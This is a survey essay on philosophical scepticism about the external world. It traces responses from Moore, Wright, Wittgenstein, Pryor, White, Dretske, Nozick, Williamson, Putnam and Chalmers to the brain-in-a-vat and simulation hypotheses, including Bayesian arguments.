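Moore admitted that he could not prove that he was holding up a hand, because he would first have to prove that he was not dreaming. He said he had conclusive evidence that he was awake but could not state all of it. He denied that this left him with mere faith. "I can know things, which I cannot prove," he said, and he counted the existence of his hands among them.

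Moore also chose between common sense and a sceptical argument by asking whether he was more certain of the common-sense belief or of the argument's premises. Russell held that nobody can know for certain that they are seeing a pencil. Moore thought this rested on four assumptions about knowledge, one of them that a belief based on induction or analogy is never certain. He was more certain that he knew there was a pencil than that any one of the four was true. This is a fair response to an argument with doubtful premises, but it is less effective against the equal-likelihood argument, which follows from the rules of probability.

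### A condition that Moore left out

Most philosophers think Moore's proof begs the question. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright imagines waking to a brightness outside his bedroom window. Whether it is evidence of the moon or of a car's headlights depends on what he already knows about the lunar cycle and the position of the room. He thinks the experience of a hand likewise supports "Here is a hand" only for someone who already has reason to accept a material world that the senses reveal. For someone with reason to think they are a brain in a vat, wired to a computer, the same experience is evidence of what the computer is doing. If Wright is correct, Moore needs support for his conclusion before he can have support for his premise, so the proof gives him no new reason to believe the conclusion.

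Moore knew about this problem. In *Moore’s Fourth Condition* (2026), Doulas examined Moore's lectures, some of them unpublished, and found that in 1928–29 he had required that a person know the premise independently of the conclusion. Moore's example of an argument that fails this requirement was that God exists because the Bible says so and God inspired the Bible. Ten years later he compared it with the argument that the logician J. N. Keynes was alive in 1884 because he wrote a preface that year. Moore thought the Keynes argument was good, but it seemed to him that nobody could know that Keynes wrote the preface without already knowing that he was alive. He could not explain how the two arguments differed, and Doulas suggests that this is why the requirement is missing from the 1939 lecture.

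We can learn from the date in the book both that Keynes wrote the preface and that he was alive, without assuming either beforehand. Seeing a hand seems to work differently, but Wright and his opponents disagree about whether it does.

Doulas also argues that Moore was aiming at idealists, not sceptics. When an idealist denies that external things exist, Moore can ask whether that claim is as certain as the existence of his hands, but a sceptic makes no rival claim for him to compare.

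### What testing depends on

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote about Moore's examples in the last eighteen months of his life, and his notes appeared in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He accepted that Moore had hands, but thought "I know" was the wrong thing to say about it. When we say we know something, we can usually explain how we found out, but in normal circumstances I am already as certain that I have two hands as I am of any evidence I could give for it. If I did doubt it, looking would not help, because I would have no more reason to trust my eyes than to believe I have hands.

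Wittgenstein thought that we can question some things only because we do not doubt others, which he compared to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A historian dating a battle compares one document with another, but does not ask whether the earth existed at the time. If it did not, none of the documents would be evidence of anything. Likewise, the OPERA physicists could suspect a cable only because they took for granted that the whole laboratory was not a dream.

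A person who tried to doubt everything at once would have nothing left to test with, however much time they had. Helmholtz had called realism a hypothesis, but Wittgenstein denied that "Here is my hand" is one, since in ordinary life we would not know what to count as testing it. He thought we neither test such basic assumptions, which he called hinges, nor know them in the ordinary way.

That seems an accurate account of how people inquire, but it does not show that their inquiries reach the truth. One of Wittgenstein's examples of a certainty was that nobody had ever been to the moon, which he thought the whole of physics ruled out. He was right that nobody had been there but wrong about physics, and four people walked on the moon in the year his notes appeared. He allowed that what we hold fast can change, as a river slowly shifts its bed. He also imagined people who consult an oracle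 where we would consult a physicist, and asked whether calling them wrong would be anything more than using our own practice to attack theirs.

A lifelong brain in a vat could share all our hinges and be mistaken. A Bayesian could represent a hinge as a proposition with a prior of 1, which no evidence can lower. But someone could instead assign a prior of 1 to the hypothesis that they live in a flawless simulation, and no evidence would lower that either.

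### Trust without evidence

Wright accepts that we need some reason to trust our senses before we can use them to learn about the world. If we could get that reason only by using our senses, our reasoning would be circular. He argues that we have a rational right to certain assumptions without any evidence for them, and calls this right entitlement. Roughly, I am entitled to an assumption if my inquiry depends on it, I have no sufficient reason to think it false, and any attempt to check it would rely on other assumptions that are no more secure. *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (Wright, 2014) is subtitled "Welfare State Epistemology" because entitlement, like a welfare benefit, is something people receive without working for it.

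Entitlement does not make an assumption any more probable. If there is a hand, there is an external world, so the existence of a hand cannot be more probable than the existence of an external world. If we had to admit a one-in-five risk that there is no external world, the risk that there is no hand would be at least one in five. Philosophers call this worry leaching, because the risk seeps from the assumption into everything that depends on it. *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (2022) analyses the worry in Bayesian terms and defends Wright's view that we may admit the risk and still be entitled to claim ordinary knowledge. Even if this view is correct, it does not answer a sceptic who asks how probable the external world is.

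Wright raised the problem of where entitlement stops, and asked what would prevent people from claiming an entitlement to believe in wood spirits or gods. Annalisa Coliva, a leading defender of hinge epistemology, answers that some assumptions are part of what it is to be rational. The rules of chess are not moves in the game, but there would be no game without them. Similarly, she argues, an experience can justify a belief about a cup only together with the assumption that there is an external world. In her view, we have no evidence for this assumption, but it is rational because it makes justification possible. Allan Hazlett has objected that hinge epistemologists offer the wrong kind of reason. If we need an assumption to justify our beliefs, that is a reason to make it, but not obviously a reason to think it true. Ohlhorst disputed Hazlett's charge in 2026.

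*Hinge Epistemology?* (2025) makes a similar point with an imaginary people, the Bostromians, who accept that they live in a computer simulation. They believe they are sitting on virtual chairs, and they check this belief and give reasons for it just as we would for ours. Coliva has argued that all human beings share the same basic methods of forming beliefs. But even if everyone shared our assumptions, the Bostromians would still be possible, and nothing in Coliva's account of rationality shows that they would be less rational than we are. Their alternative to realism fits experience equally well, and they can defend their hinge as Coliva defends ours.

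In *Hinges, radical skepticism, relativism and alethic pluralism*, Coliva agrees that a hinge may be inescapable without being true. Her "local" theory does not answer global sceptical challenges, but she says this is no objection to it. She has also proposed that hinges are true in a different sense from ordinary statements. Echeverri (2024) argues in *Moderatism and Truth* that this proposal does not protect their truth from the sceptic. If "There is an external world" were true only in the sense that our practice requires us to accept it, a solipsist could agree that it is true.

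Duncan Pritchard's *Epistemic Angst* (2015) gives a different response to a familiar sceptical argument. The argument relies on a principle called closure, which implies that if I am justified in believing that I have hands, I can deduce that I am not a handless brain in a vat and be justified in believing that too. Some philosophers reject closure, but Pritchard keeps it and limits it to beliefs we can form by reasoning. In *Scepticism and Epistemic Angst, Redux* he discusses the "non-belief" account of hinges, on which our commitment to a hinge is not a belief of this kind, because we did not reason our way to it and reasons would not make us give it up.

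Pritchard grants that our beliefs as a whole have no rational basis, but holds that each ordinary belief can still have good local support. *Hinge Epistemology?* argues that this does not really escape scepticism, because the local reasons still depend on assumptions for which we have no reason. Hinges are only part of Pritchard's reply to scepticism, which he treats as two distinct paradoxes, as Coliva (2018) explains in *Strange Bedfellows*. One depends on closure, and the other on the claim that our evidence does not favour our ordinary beliefs over the possibility that we are brains in vats. He answers the second by arguing that someone who really sees a hand has better evidence than a brain in a vat whose experience feels the same.

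### Believing what you see

James Pryor thinks that Wright asks for too much. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000) he argues that when I seem to see a hand, the experience itself justifies me in believing that there is one. As long as I have no reasons for doubt, I do not first need a reason to think that my senses work or that I am not in a vat. If someone tells me that the room is full of wax models, my justification weakens or disappears. Pryor calls this view dogmatism.

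Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* gives the example of a laptop. I believe its battery is flat because the indicator reads 0% and because I have reasons to believe that the indicator shows the charge. But if I feel pain, I need no second belief to justify me in thinking I am in pain. Dogmatists say that seeing a hand likewise justifies me in thinking there is a hand, without a second belief. When asked why we think there is an apple on the table, we normally say "Because I see it", and do not add that our eyes are reliable.

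Pryor wants only to show non-sceptics how to resist sceptical arguments, and does not expect to refute sceptics from premises they accept. In a paper translated into French as *Quel est le problème de l’argument de Moore ?*, he argues that Moore's proof can add to Moore's justification for believing in an external world, although it will not persuade anyone who doubts that there is one. A brain in a vat would have the same justification for believing that it had hands, so dogmatism shows at most that the belief is reasonable.

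### White's objection

If seeing a hand justifies me in believing that it is a hand, it should also give me a reason to think that it is not a perfect fake. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argued that it cannot. Let H be the hypothesis that this is a real hand, S the hypothesis that it is a fake that looks exactly like one, and E the statement that it looks like a hand. S implies E, so P(E | S) = 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

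P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E) = P(S) / P(E) ≥ P(S)

The last step holds because P(E) is at most 1, and dividing by such a number cannot make P(S) smaller. So learning E cannot lower the probability of the fake, and raises it unless E was already certain or the fake had no probability to begin with. The probability that it is not a fake therefore cannot go up. A real hand is not a fake, so H can never be more probable than not-S, and

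P(H | E) ≤ P(not-S | E) ≤ P(not-S)

Looking can leave me 99% confident that this is a hand only if I was already at least 99% confident that it was not a fake.

In White's example, while Jack sleeps, someone draws one of three cards at random and follows its instruction: replace his hands with perfect fakes, leave them alone, or cut them off and leave stumps. Jack knows this, and wakes with his arms under the sheets. The chance that he does not have fake hands is two thirds. He then lifts his arms, sees what look like hands, and can rule out the stumps. This raises the chance that he has real hands from a third to a half, but lowers the chance that he does not have fake hands from two thirds to a half.

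White also used a case with population figures. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a set of course notes on his paper, writes it out in algebra. Suppose that of 10,000 people, 9,900 have a real right hand, 10 have a perfect fake and 90 have neither. A woman picked at random takes her right arm out of her coat pocket and waves.

| Hypothesis | Before she waves | After she waves |
|---|---|---|
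| Real hand | 99% | 99.899% |
| Perfect fake | 0.1% | 0.101% |
| Neither | 0.9% | 0% |
| Not a fake | 99.9% | 99.899% |

The wave makes a real hand more probable only by ruling out the ninety people who have neither a real hand nor a fake. The odds of a real hand against a fake stay at 990 to 1, so the reason to dismiss the fake comes entirely from the population figures. We have no such figures for worlds and vats, as Nagel complained about Reichenbach's argument.

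White's result shows that, if we learn from experience in this way, we need to be confident in advance that the sceptical hypothesis is false. It does not show that belief in the hand is unreasonable, since that confidence might come from an entitlement like Wright's or from something that makes the hypothesis improbable to begin with.

White's paper also contains an objection that does not use probabilities. Suppose I test my colour vision by looking at a series of cards. I note that one looks red and is red, the next looks blue and is blue, and so on, and conclude that I never make mistakes. The test is plainly worthless, but if looking at each card justifies my belief about its colour, it is hard to say where I went wrong.

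### The dogmatists' replies

Nico Silins accepts White's inequality but denies that it refutes dogmatism. Whenever I am justified in believing that I have a hand, I am also justified in believing that I exist, but my justification for believing in the hand does not rest on my justification for believing that I exist. Similarly, when I believe I see a hand, I may need to be justified in believing that it is not a fake, even if my belief in the hand does not rest on that justification. Moretti finds this unconvincing because White's result is that my confidence in the hand can never exceed my earlier confidence that it is not a fake, and the natural explanation is that the first rests on the second.

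Some dogmatists would rather change the theory of probability. White's derivation assumes that the probabilities of "fake" and "not fake" add up to 1, so that one must fall if the other rises. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, point out that this assumption fails in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "either this is so or it is not" as a law. Someone with no evidence could then give both statements a low probability, and an experience could raise both. Smith, in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, argues that the Bayesian objection survives the change of logic. Even if it did not, giving up the ordinary rules would be a serious drawback, since they seem to give the right answer about Jack.

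In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Miller questions whether E is what we learn when we look. E describes how things look to me, but dogmatists hold that an experience also directly justifies a belief about the hand. Miller therefore suggests that we raise the probability of H itself and adjust our other beliefs to fit, using a rule devised by Richard Jeffrey that lets us do this without becoming certain of H. Suppose that seeing the woman wave directly raises the probability of a real hand to 99.99% and rules out "neither". The probability of a fake then falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, so the experience counts against the fake after all.

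This is consistent with the rules of probability, so White has not shown that a Bayesian cannot be a dogmatist. But Jeffrey's rule does not specify how far an experience should raise the probability of H. Given the population figures, the right answer was 99.899%, and Jack would be wrong to become 90% confident that his hands were real. A dogmatist can say that Jack's knowledge of the cards is a reason for doubt, one we lack in ordinary life. It would still be odd if looking did more to rule out a fake for someone who did not know how common fakes were than for someone who knew that they were one in a thousand.

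Moretti gives White a similar reply, distinguishing the experience of a hand from the belief that one is having it. He argues that the experience alone can count against the hand being fake. But he agrees with White that once I also notice that I am having the experience, my justification for ruling out a fake should go down. People who are wondering whether they are brains in vats have usually noticed how things look to them, so they could not rely on the experience alone.

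Moretti thinks that whether dogmatism helps against the sceptic depends on where prior probabilities come from. If we can use considerations other than experience, such as simplicity, to judge how probable a hypothesis is before we have evidence, he thinks dogmatism probably adds nothing to the case against scepticism.

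## Brains in vats and theories of meaning and knowledge, 1970 to 2026

Fred Dretske, Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers each tried to make the sceptical hypothesis that we are brains in vats harmless without finding evidence against it. Dretske proposed in 1970 that we can know we have hands without knowing that we are not brains in vats. Putnam argued in 1981 that a lifelong brain in a vat could not think that it was one. Since 2003 Chalmers has argued that people who spent their whole lives in a simulation would be mostly right about the world around them. Dogmatists and hinge epistemologists defend our right to dismiss the sceptical hypothesis.

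### The argument from closure

The argument that Dretske attacked runs as follows:

1. I do not know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
2. If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The second premise depends on closure, which Pritchard keeps in a limited form. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly states closure for knowledge as the principle that, necessarily, if you know A, and believe B because A implies it, then you know B. Without the "because" condition, the principle would also cover people who know A but believe B out of wishful thinking.

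Closure is weaker than the principle behind Descartes's dream argument, which is that to know something we must rule out everything incompatible with our knowing it. The Duke of Devonshire dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords while he really was speaking there. So "I am speaking in the House of Lords" does not imply "I am not dreaming", and closure does not require a speaker there to know that he is awake. The sceptic therefore specifies a handless brain in a vat, because having hands does imply that one is not such a brain.

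Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, noticed that Moore and the sceptic both rely on closure. Moore starts from his knowledge that he has hands and concludes that he knows the sceptical hypothesis is false, while the sceptic reasons in the opposite direction. Dretske doubted the principle. If tomatoes are growing in an apple tree, then physical objects are growing in it, but only the first fact is strange. Explanations are similar. Suppose Brenda ordered no dessert because she was full. It follows that she did not order dessert and throw it at the waiter, but her being full does not explain why she didn't do that.

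Dretske thought that knowledge, like explanation, depends on which alternatives are relevant, roughly those that might have come about if things had been different. In his best-known example, you take your son to the zoo and tell him that the animals in a pen marked "Zebras" are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has disguised. But disguised mules would look the same and stand behind the same sign, so your evidence does not count against them. Dretske granted that such a trick would be implausible, but he thought you do not know it has not happened unless you have checked. In his view, you still know that the animals are zebras, because disguised mules are not a relevant alternative at an ordinary zoo.

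The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the example counts against closure only if the same evidence has to support both beliefs, which closure does not require. You might know from what you know about zoos that the animals are not disguised mules, or you might infer it from their being zebras.

Probability obeys closure, whether or not knowledge does, because a statement can never be more probable than something it implies. Dretske was mistaken to include "in relation to our evidence it is probable that" among the expressions that behave like "knows that". A parent who thinks it 99% probable that the animals are zebras must think it at least 99% probable that they are not disguised mules. Denying closure for knowledge therefore does not affect White's inequality or the equal-likelihood argument.

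### Beliefs that track the facts

Robert Nozick arrived at the same conclusion as Dretske from a definition of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his book of 1981, holds that a person knows something when four conditions are met:

1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

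The third condition, which philosophers call sensitivity, concerns situations in which the belief is false, but only those most like the actual one, so it does not require that the person could never be wrong. Under the fourth condition, a person in a tank does not know they are in one if their captors happen to give them that true belief, because the captors could easily have given them a different one.

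Nozick wrote about knowledge while sitting in a chair in Jerusalem. If he had not been sitting there awake, he would have been standing, asleep or in some nearby town, and would not have believed that he was sitting there awake. On his account, he therefore knew that he was sitting there awake. But if he had been floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while scientists stimulated his brain, he would still have believed that he was not in the tank. So, on the same account, he did not know that he was not in the tank, although his being in Jerusalem implied it.

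He also accused the sceptic of inconsistency. The sceptic says we do not know we are outside the tank because we would believe the same thing inside it. This assumes that knowledge has to vary with the facts, but a belief can vary with one fact without varying with everything that fact implies. A sceptic who uses this standard to support the first premise therefore cannot rely on closure to support the second.

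Saul Kripke's counterexample to sensitivity builds on a case that Goldman (1976) made famous in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through a district full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at a real one, but most philosophers say he does not know it is a barn. Kripke added that in this district only real barns are red. Henry, unaware of this, sees a red barn. If it had not been a red barn, he would not have believed it was, because a fake in its place would have been another colour. But if it had not been a barn at all, he might have seen a fake and taken it for a barn. By Nozick's third condition, Henry knows he is looking at a red barn but does not know he is looking at a barn.

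Nozick's defenders can reply that we should also consider how Henry forms his belief. If he infers "It is a barn" from "It is a red barn", he would not have made that inference while looking at a fake. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* develops a theory of this general kind that keeps closure. It requires a person's reasons for a belief to be ones they would not have if the belief were false. With this repair, Henry knows both that it is a barn and that it is a red barn. But Alspector-Kelly thinks he knows neither, since he doesn't know that the colour matters.

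A second difficulty needs no barns. Dretske and Nozick both accepted that someone who knows A also knows "A or B". If I know that I have hands, I therefore know this:

I have hands, or I am not a handless brain in a vat.

Anyone with hands is not a handless brain in a vat, so "I am not a handless brain in a vat, and I have hands" is true in exactly the same cases as "I have hands". Dretske and Nozick accepted that someone who knows a statement also knows its logical equivalents, at least if the person believes them because they are equivalent. So if I know that I have hands, I know the longer statement too. If knowing a conjunction means knowing each half, I also know that I am not a handless brain in a vat, which both of them denied. To keep denying it, they would have to give up one of these two rules, and both seem harmless.

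Critics also find it absurd to say "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I am not a handless brain in a vat". Alspector-Kelly offers a partial defence, using an example in which he and his wife read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she is buying coffee, a ticket agent tells him that the timetable has not changed. He can sensibly say that his wife knows when the train leaves but does not know that the timetable is unchanged. The remark about hands may sound absurd only because the speaker is talking about themselves.

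Nozick said that he wanted to explain how knowledge is possible and did not expect to convince the sceptic. His explanation works if the world is roughly as we think. In that case, if I had no hands, the most likely reason would be an accident, and I would notice that they were gone. Someone who wonders whether they are a brain in a vat cannot assume that the world is roughly as we think.

### Reliable beliefs and better evidence

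Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. David Armstrong, one of the first reliabilists, compared a person who knows something to a thermometer that reliably shows the temperature. A thermometer can do this without any proof that it works. In the same way, if my eyes are reliable, I can know that there is a hand in front of me without first refuting the hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat.

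Reliabilism makes knowledge depend on facts that the sceptic disputes. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen also objected in 1983 that a demon's victim who has the same experiences as I do, and reasons as carefully, seems as reasonable as I am in believing in tables. The victim's senses are unreliable, so a simple reliabilist has to call the belief unjustified. Reliabilists also have trouble explaining why it is worthless to test my colour vision by looking at cards and checking that each one is the colour it looks. If my eyes are reliable, I know both what colour each card is and what colour it looks, and it is hard to say why the matches don't show that my eyes are reliable.

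Timothy Williamson drew a more radical conclusion in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He argued that a person's evidence is everything the person knows. The equal-likelihood argument assumes that evidence consists of experience, so that I have the same evidence whether I am seeing my hands or am a brain in a vat. Williamson rejects this premise. If I really see my hands, my evidence includes K, the fact that I have hands. On the hypothesis V that I am a handless brain in a vat, K is impossible, so

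P(K | V) = 0 and therefore P(V | K) = 0

The brain in the vat knows only that it seems to have hands, and this is equally probable on both hypotheses. Bayes' theorem still applies, but someone who is not deceived has different evidence to put into it than the brain does. Pritchard's reply to the sceptic relied on a similar difference.

Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, argues that this makes evidence too powerful. Suppose he rolls two dice where you cannot see them. If both land on six, he puts a wax apple on his desk, and otherwise a real apple that looks just like it. You know this, and you look at the desk. The dice landed on three and four, so you are looking at a real apple. If your evidence includes the fact that it is real, you can work out that the dice did not both land on six. But the apple would have looked the same either way, so the probability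 of a double six should still be 1 in 36.

One might answer that you don't know the apple is real because a double six could easily have happened. Schwarz therefore changes the example to use the wax apple only if the third and fourth decimal digits of the gravitational constant are both 9. They are 4 and 3, and they would not both be 9 in any situation like ours. Yet someone who does not know the digits cannot learn anything about them by looking at an apple.

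Critics complain that Williamson's view helps only people who are not being deceived. A brain in a vat also believes that it has hands, so it would put K into the formula and wrongly give the vat hypothesis a probability of zero. Williamson accepts that we cannot always tell what our evidence is. He may be right, but people deciding how much to worry about the vat hypothesis do not know which calculation applies to them. Schwarz thinks we do better to admit that our evidence is compatible with our being brains in vats, and to hold that the hypothesis was improbable to begin with.

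### What a brain in a vat could mean

An ant crawling over sand might leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Putnam pointed out in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. He thought that words and mental images also need more than resemblance to refer to things. He then imagined a universe in which all conscious beings are, and always have been, brains in a vat that automatic machinery looks after. The machinery gives them experiences of an ordinary world. His argument, with some steps filled in, is this:

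1. A word refers to things of some kind only if its use has a suitable causal connection with them.
2. A lifelong brain's use of "vat" has no such connection with real vats. The real vat keeps the brain alive, but it has no more to do with the word "vat" than with the word "tree".
3. So the brain's word "vat" does not refer to real vats. It refers at most to the apparent vats in the brain's experience, or to the parts of the program that produce them.
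4. The brain is not in one of those. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false.
5. If I am not a brain in a vat, my thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false too.
6. So the thought is false in either case, and I am not a brain in a vat.

The last step has caused the most trouble. A brain in a vat could go through the same reasoning in the same words and reach a true conclusion, but that conclusion would mean only that the brain was not in an apparent vat. To get from "My sentence is false" to "I am not in a vat", I have to know that my word "vat" refers to vats. I can say that it does, but the brain can say the same about its own word. Many critics have objected that if Putnam were right, we could not know what our own words mean. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that we can, even if the reference of our words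 depends on causes.

Even if Ludwig is right, the worry can be restated. Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, who criticised Reichenbach) suggested in 1986 that I might be in a situation like the brain's and have no words for it. Nozick objected that the scientists running the tank could feed their subject Putnam's argument, along with a false feeling that it was convincing. This objection works against any argument, including the sceptic's.

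The second step of the argument fails for anyone who has not spent their whole life in a vat. Suppose scientists removed my brain last week and put it in a vat. I learned the word "vat" over many years from people who had seen vats, so it still refers to them, and if I now think "I am a brain in a vat", I am right. Putnam's argument therefore gives me no reason to think this did not happen. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, cites eight philosophers who have made this objection, including Wright in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (1992). The hypothesis takes an external world for granted and is less sweeping than the one Putnam attacked, because I would still be right about my childhood and about Paris being in France, but I would be wrong about my hands and everything else I seemed to see.

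In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), Chalmers doubts that Putnam's theory applies to enough words. Putnam had argued for it with the example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which people there call "water", is not H₂O, so their word refers to a different liquid from ours. Chalmers thinks such examples are much harder to construct for words like "three", "person", "see" or "cause". A brain in a vat that thought "I am talking to three philosophers" might mean just what we would mean, and be wrong. Stating solipsism also seems to require only words of this kind. Someone could understand "Nothing exists except this experience" without ever having contact with anything outside that experience.

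### Tables made of computation

Putnam remarked in passing that when a brain that has always been in a vat thinks "There is a tree in front of me", it may be right, because its word "tree" may refer to part of the program. O. K. Bouwsma had argued in 1949 that Descartes's demon deceives nobody if no human could ever discover the deception. Chalmers thinks the idea of an illusion that nobody could discover makes sense, so he needed a different argument that its victims' beliefs are mostly true.

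In a 2003 essay on the film *The Matrix*, David Chalmers treated the simulation hypothesis as a claim about what physical things are made of. When physicists found that a table is mostly empty space, we did not conclude that there are no tables. Chalmers argued that if physical particles turned out to consist of computation, there would likewise still be particles, tables and hands. He therefore accepts closure but rejects the sceptic's second premise, that having hands implies not being in a simulation, because one's hands might be made of computation. On this view, a person can know that they have hands without knowing whether they are in a simulation.

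The 2018 paper gives a more technical argument for the same conclusion:

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. If a structural claim of this kind is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.
3. So ordinary physical claims that are true in the first are true in the second.

(Chalmers leaves out negative claims, such as that nothing exists beyond our universe, because a simulation needs a computer as well.)

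To turn a physical claim into a structural one, he uses a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We replace the word "mass" with "the property that plays the mass role", which involves making things hard to accelerate, responding to gravity and causing experiences of heaviness. The claim that there is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me then becomes roughly

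∃x ∃φ ∃ψ [R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3]

In words, there is an object x, a quantity φ that plays the mass role and a quantity ψ that plays the distance role, such that φ is 2 for x and ψ is 3 between x and me. In a complete simulation, x is a data structure, and φ and ψ are properties that the computer stores and updates. They affect one another and my experience in the right pattern, so the claim is true.

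The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that a claim about pure pattern conveys almost no information, because we can find any pattern in any large enough collection if we may group its members however we like. Chalmers therefore requires the properties to be reasonably natural and to stand in the right causal relations. A heap of sand does not contain my table merely because someone could pair its grains with the table's particles.

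Chalmers also considers a computer that simulates the Empire State Building. The real building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, but the circuits that simulate it might weigh a few grams. If mass is a matter of structure, the simulated building would seem to have the same mass as the real one. Chalmers replies that "mass" refers to whatever plays the mass role in the speaker's own world. The simulated building therefore has only virtual mass if we are not in a simulation ourselves. If we have always been in one, mass has always been a computational property, and the building we call the Empire State Building does have a mass of 331 million kilograms.

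Many people still feel that in a simulation nothing would really be in front of them. They think they understand what distance is, not merely what role it plays. Chalmers considers this intuition the best way to resist his argument. He answers that relativity and string theory already suggest that space is not what it seems, yet people are still six feet tall. This shows that we can keep our idea of space despite some surprises from physics. His critics doubt that we could keep it if we discovered that the space around us is a set of numbers in a machine.

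If Chalmers is right, the odds between ordinary reality and a flawless simulation stay the same but matter less. The 1% probability that the flawless simulation kept in the earlier example would no longer count against the existence of tables. Some simulations would still mislead us. If the computer modelled only the solar system in detail, our beliefs about distant galaxies would be false.

### Simulated friends and no world at all

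Helton asks whether Chalmers's structural account could also show that other people have minds. She imagines a brain in a vat whose friends are "brute force" programs, which produce the right words and movements by looking up each response in an enormous table. Chalmers can say that carrying simulated passengers along simulated tracks is all it takes for a simulated train to be a train. A simulated friend smiles and talks about good news, but Helton argues that a look-up table feels no joy, however well it imitates a joyful person. The structural account would wrongly imply that this friend feels joy if it applied to joy, and if it does not apply, it cannot rule out that one's real friends are also such programs.

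Helton argues that much of our other knowledge depends on knowing about minds. We could not know much about politics, religion or art without knowing that the people involved have beliefs or desires. Chalmers does not claim to have answered scepticism about other minds, and Helton says that he is not her target. In *Chalmers v Chalmers*, Stoljar makes the related objection that Chalmers's structuralism is inconsistent with his dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical.

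Radical solipsism is an even harder case for Chalmers, because a structure must be the structure of something. In a simulation, a data structure can play the role of the loose fibre that nobody was looking at in 2009. In a perfect dream, Chalmers thinks an unconscious part of the dreamer's mind could contain a complete model of the world and play the same role. The radical solipsist denies that there is a computer or an unconscious mind. That leaves only one stream of experience, and nothing in it could be the fibre while nobody sees it.

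Chalmers grants that if there were no external world, and experience were regular only by coincidence, our ordinary physical beliefs would be false. He rejects that hypothesis by inference to the best explanation, as Russell did. He needs less from the inference than Russell, because he only has to show that some explanation of our experience is better than none, not that ordinary matter explains it better than a computer or a demon would.

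A solipsist can reply that the order in our experience is not a coincidence, because experience follows its own laws. Chalmers holds that any reasonable explanation of this order must involve a structure outside experience, which would make many of our beliefs true. The solipsist's laws involve no such structure, so Chalmers, like Russell, can reject them only by assuming that worse explanations are less likely to be true.

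## Simplicity, explanation and prior probability, 1990 to 2026

Since 1990 several philosophers have tried to defend the assumption about explanations that Russell and Chalmers relied on, or to replace it with rules for prior probabilities. Either could give us a reason to prefer realism to an empirically equivalent rival.

Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, first strengthens the sceptic's hypothesis. A demon who somehow causes my experiences explains very little, so Vogel suggests that the sceptic should instead suppose that a computer holds an entry for each ordinary object, and that these entries affect one another and my experience in the same pattern as the objects would. This hypothesis has the same structure as the real-world account, and at first sight it explains as much with as few laws.

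Vogel thinks the copy is a worse explanation of shape and position. If there is a ball on the table, geometry guarantees that its outline is round from every side. The computer's entry for the ball is not a sphere, so the sceptic needs an extra law to make the entry behave like one. Similarly, two solid objects cannot be in the same place, but two entries could contain the same coordinates unless the program prevented it. The sceptic has to add these facts, which already follow from the realist's idea of objects in space.

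Laurence BonJour made a related argument in 2003, using the example of a matchbox. As I turn the box or walk around it, the shapes I see change smoothly, and a box with six flat sides explains the series. A deceiver who produces the same series needs something like a plan of a matchbox, and must keep working out from it what I should see next. BonJour thought this two-stage explanation was less likely from the start than one in which the box's shape directly determines what I see.

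Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, uses the geometry of what we see to defend realism. Three lines that meet in a Y might be the corner of a box, or three separate sticks that happen to line up from where I am standing. If I step sideways and the lines still meet, that is strong evidence for the corner, because the sticks would almost certainly no longer appear to meet. We can work out which views a shape allows without doing any experiments. For example, a disc looks elliptical from most directions, circular only from straight in front and like a line only from the edge. Over time, our views fit together as views of solid objects in a three-dimensional space, and Hasan argues that realism explains this better than any of the traditional sceptical hypotheses. He accepts that belief in realism is justified only if realism is more probable than all its rivals combined. He is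 inclined to think it is, but does not argue for this.

*Skepticism and elegance* (2013) objects that Vogel overlooks the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. Geometry guarantees that a ball has a round outline, but not that anyone who looks at it experiences roundness. The realist needs further laws about light, eyes and brains to explain that experience. The sceptic could use a single law linking the computer's entry directly to the experience, and this law might be no more complex than the realist's geometry and further laws together. Chalmers would add that if the copy reproduced all the structure of space, it would contain balls and matchboxes after all.

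### A million random pixels

Huemer tries to argue directly from probabilities, without ranking explanations. His broad vat hypothesis leaves open what experiences the scientists produce. To show how little we could predict from it, he wrote a program that fills a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, choosing each pixel's colour at random from about 16.7 million. There are about 10 to the power of 7.2 million possible images. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower is among them, but the 200 images Huemer generated all looked like the static on an untuned television. He thinks nearly all the sequences of experience a computer could give a brain would be just as meaningless.

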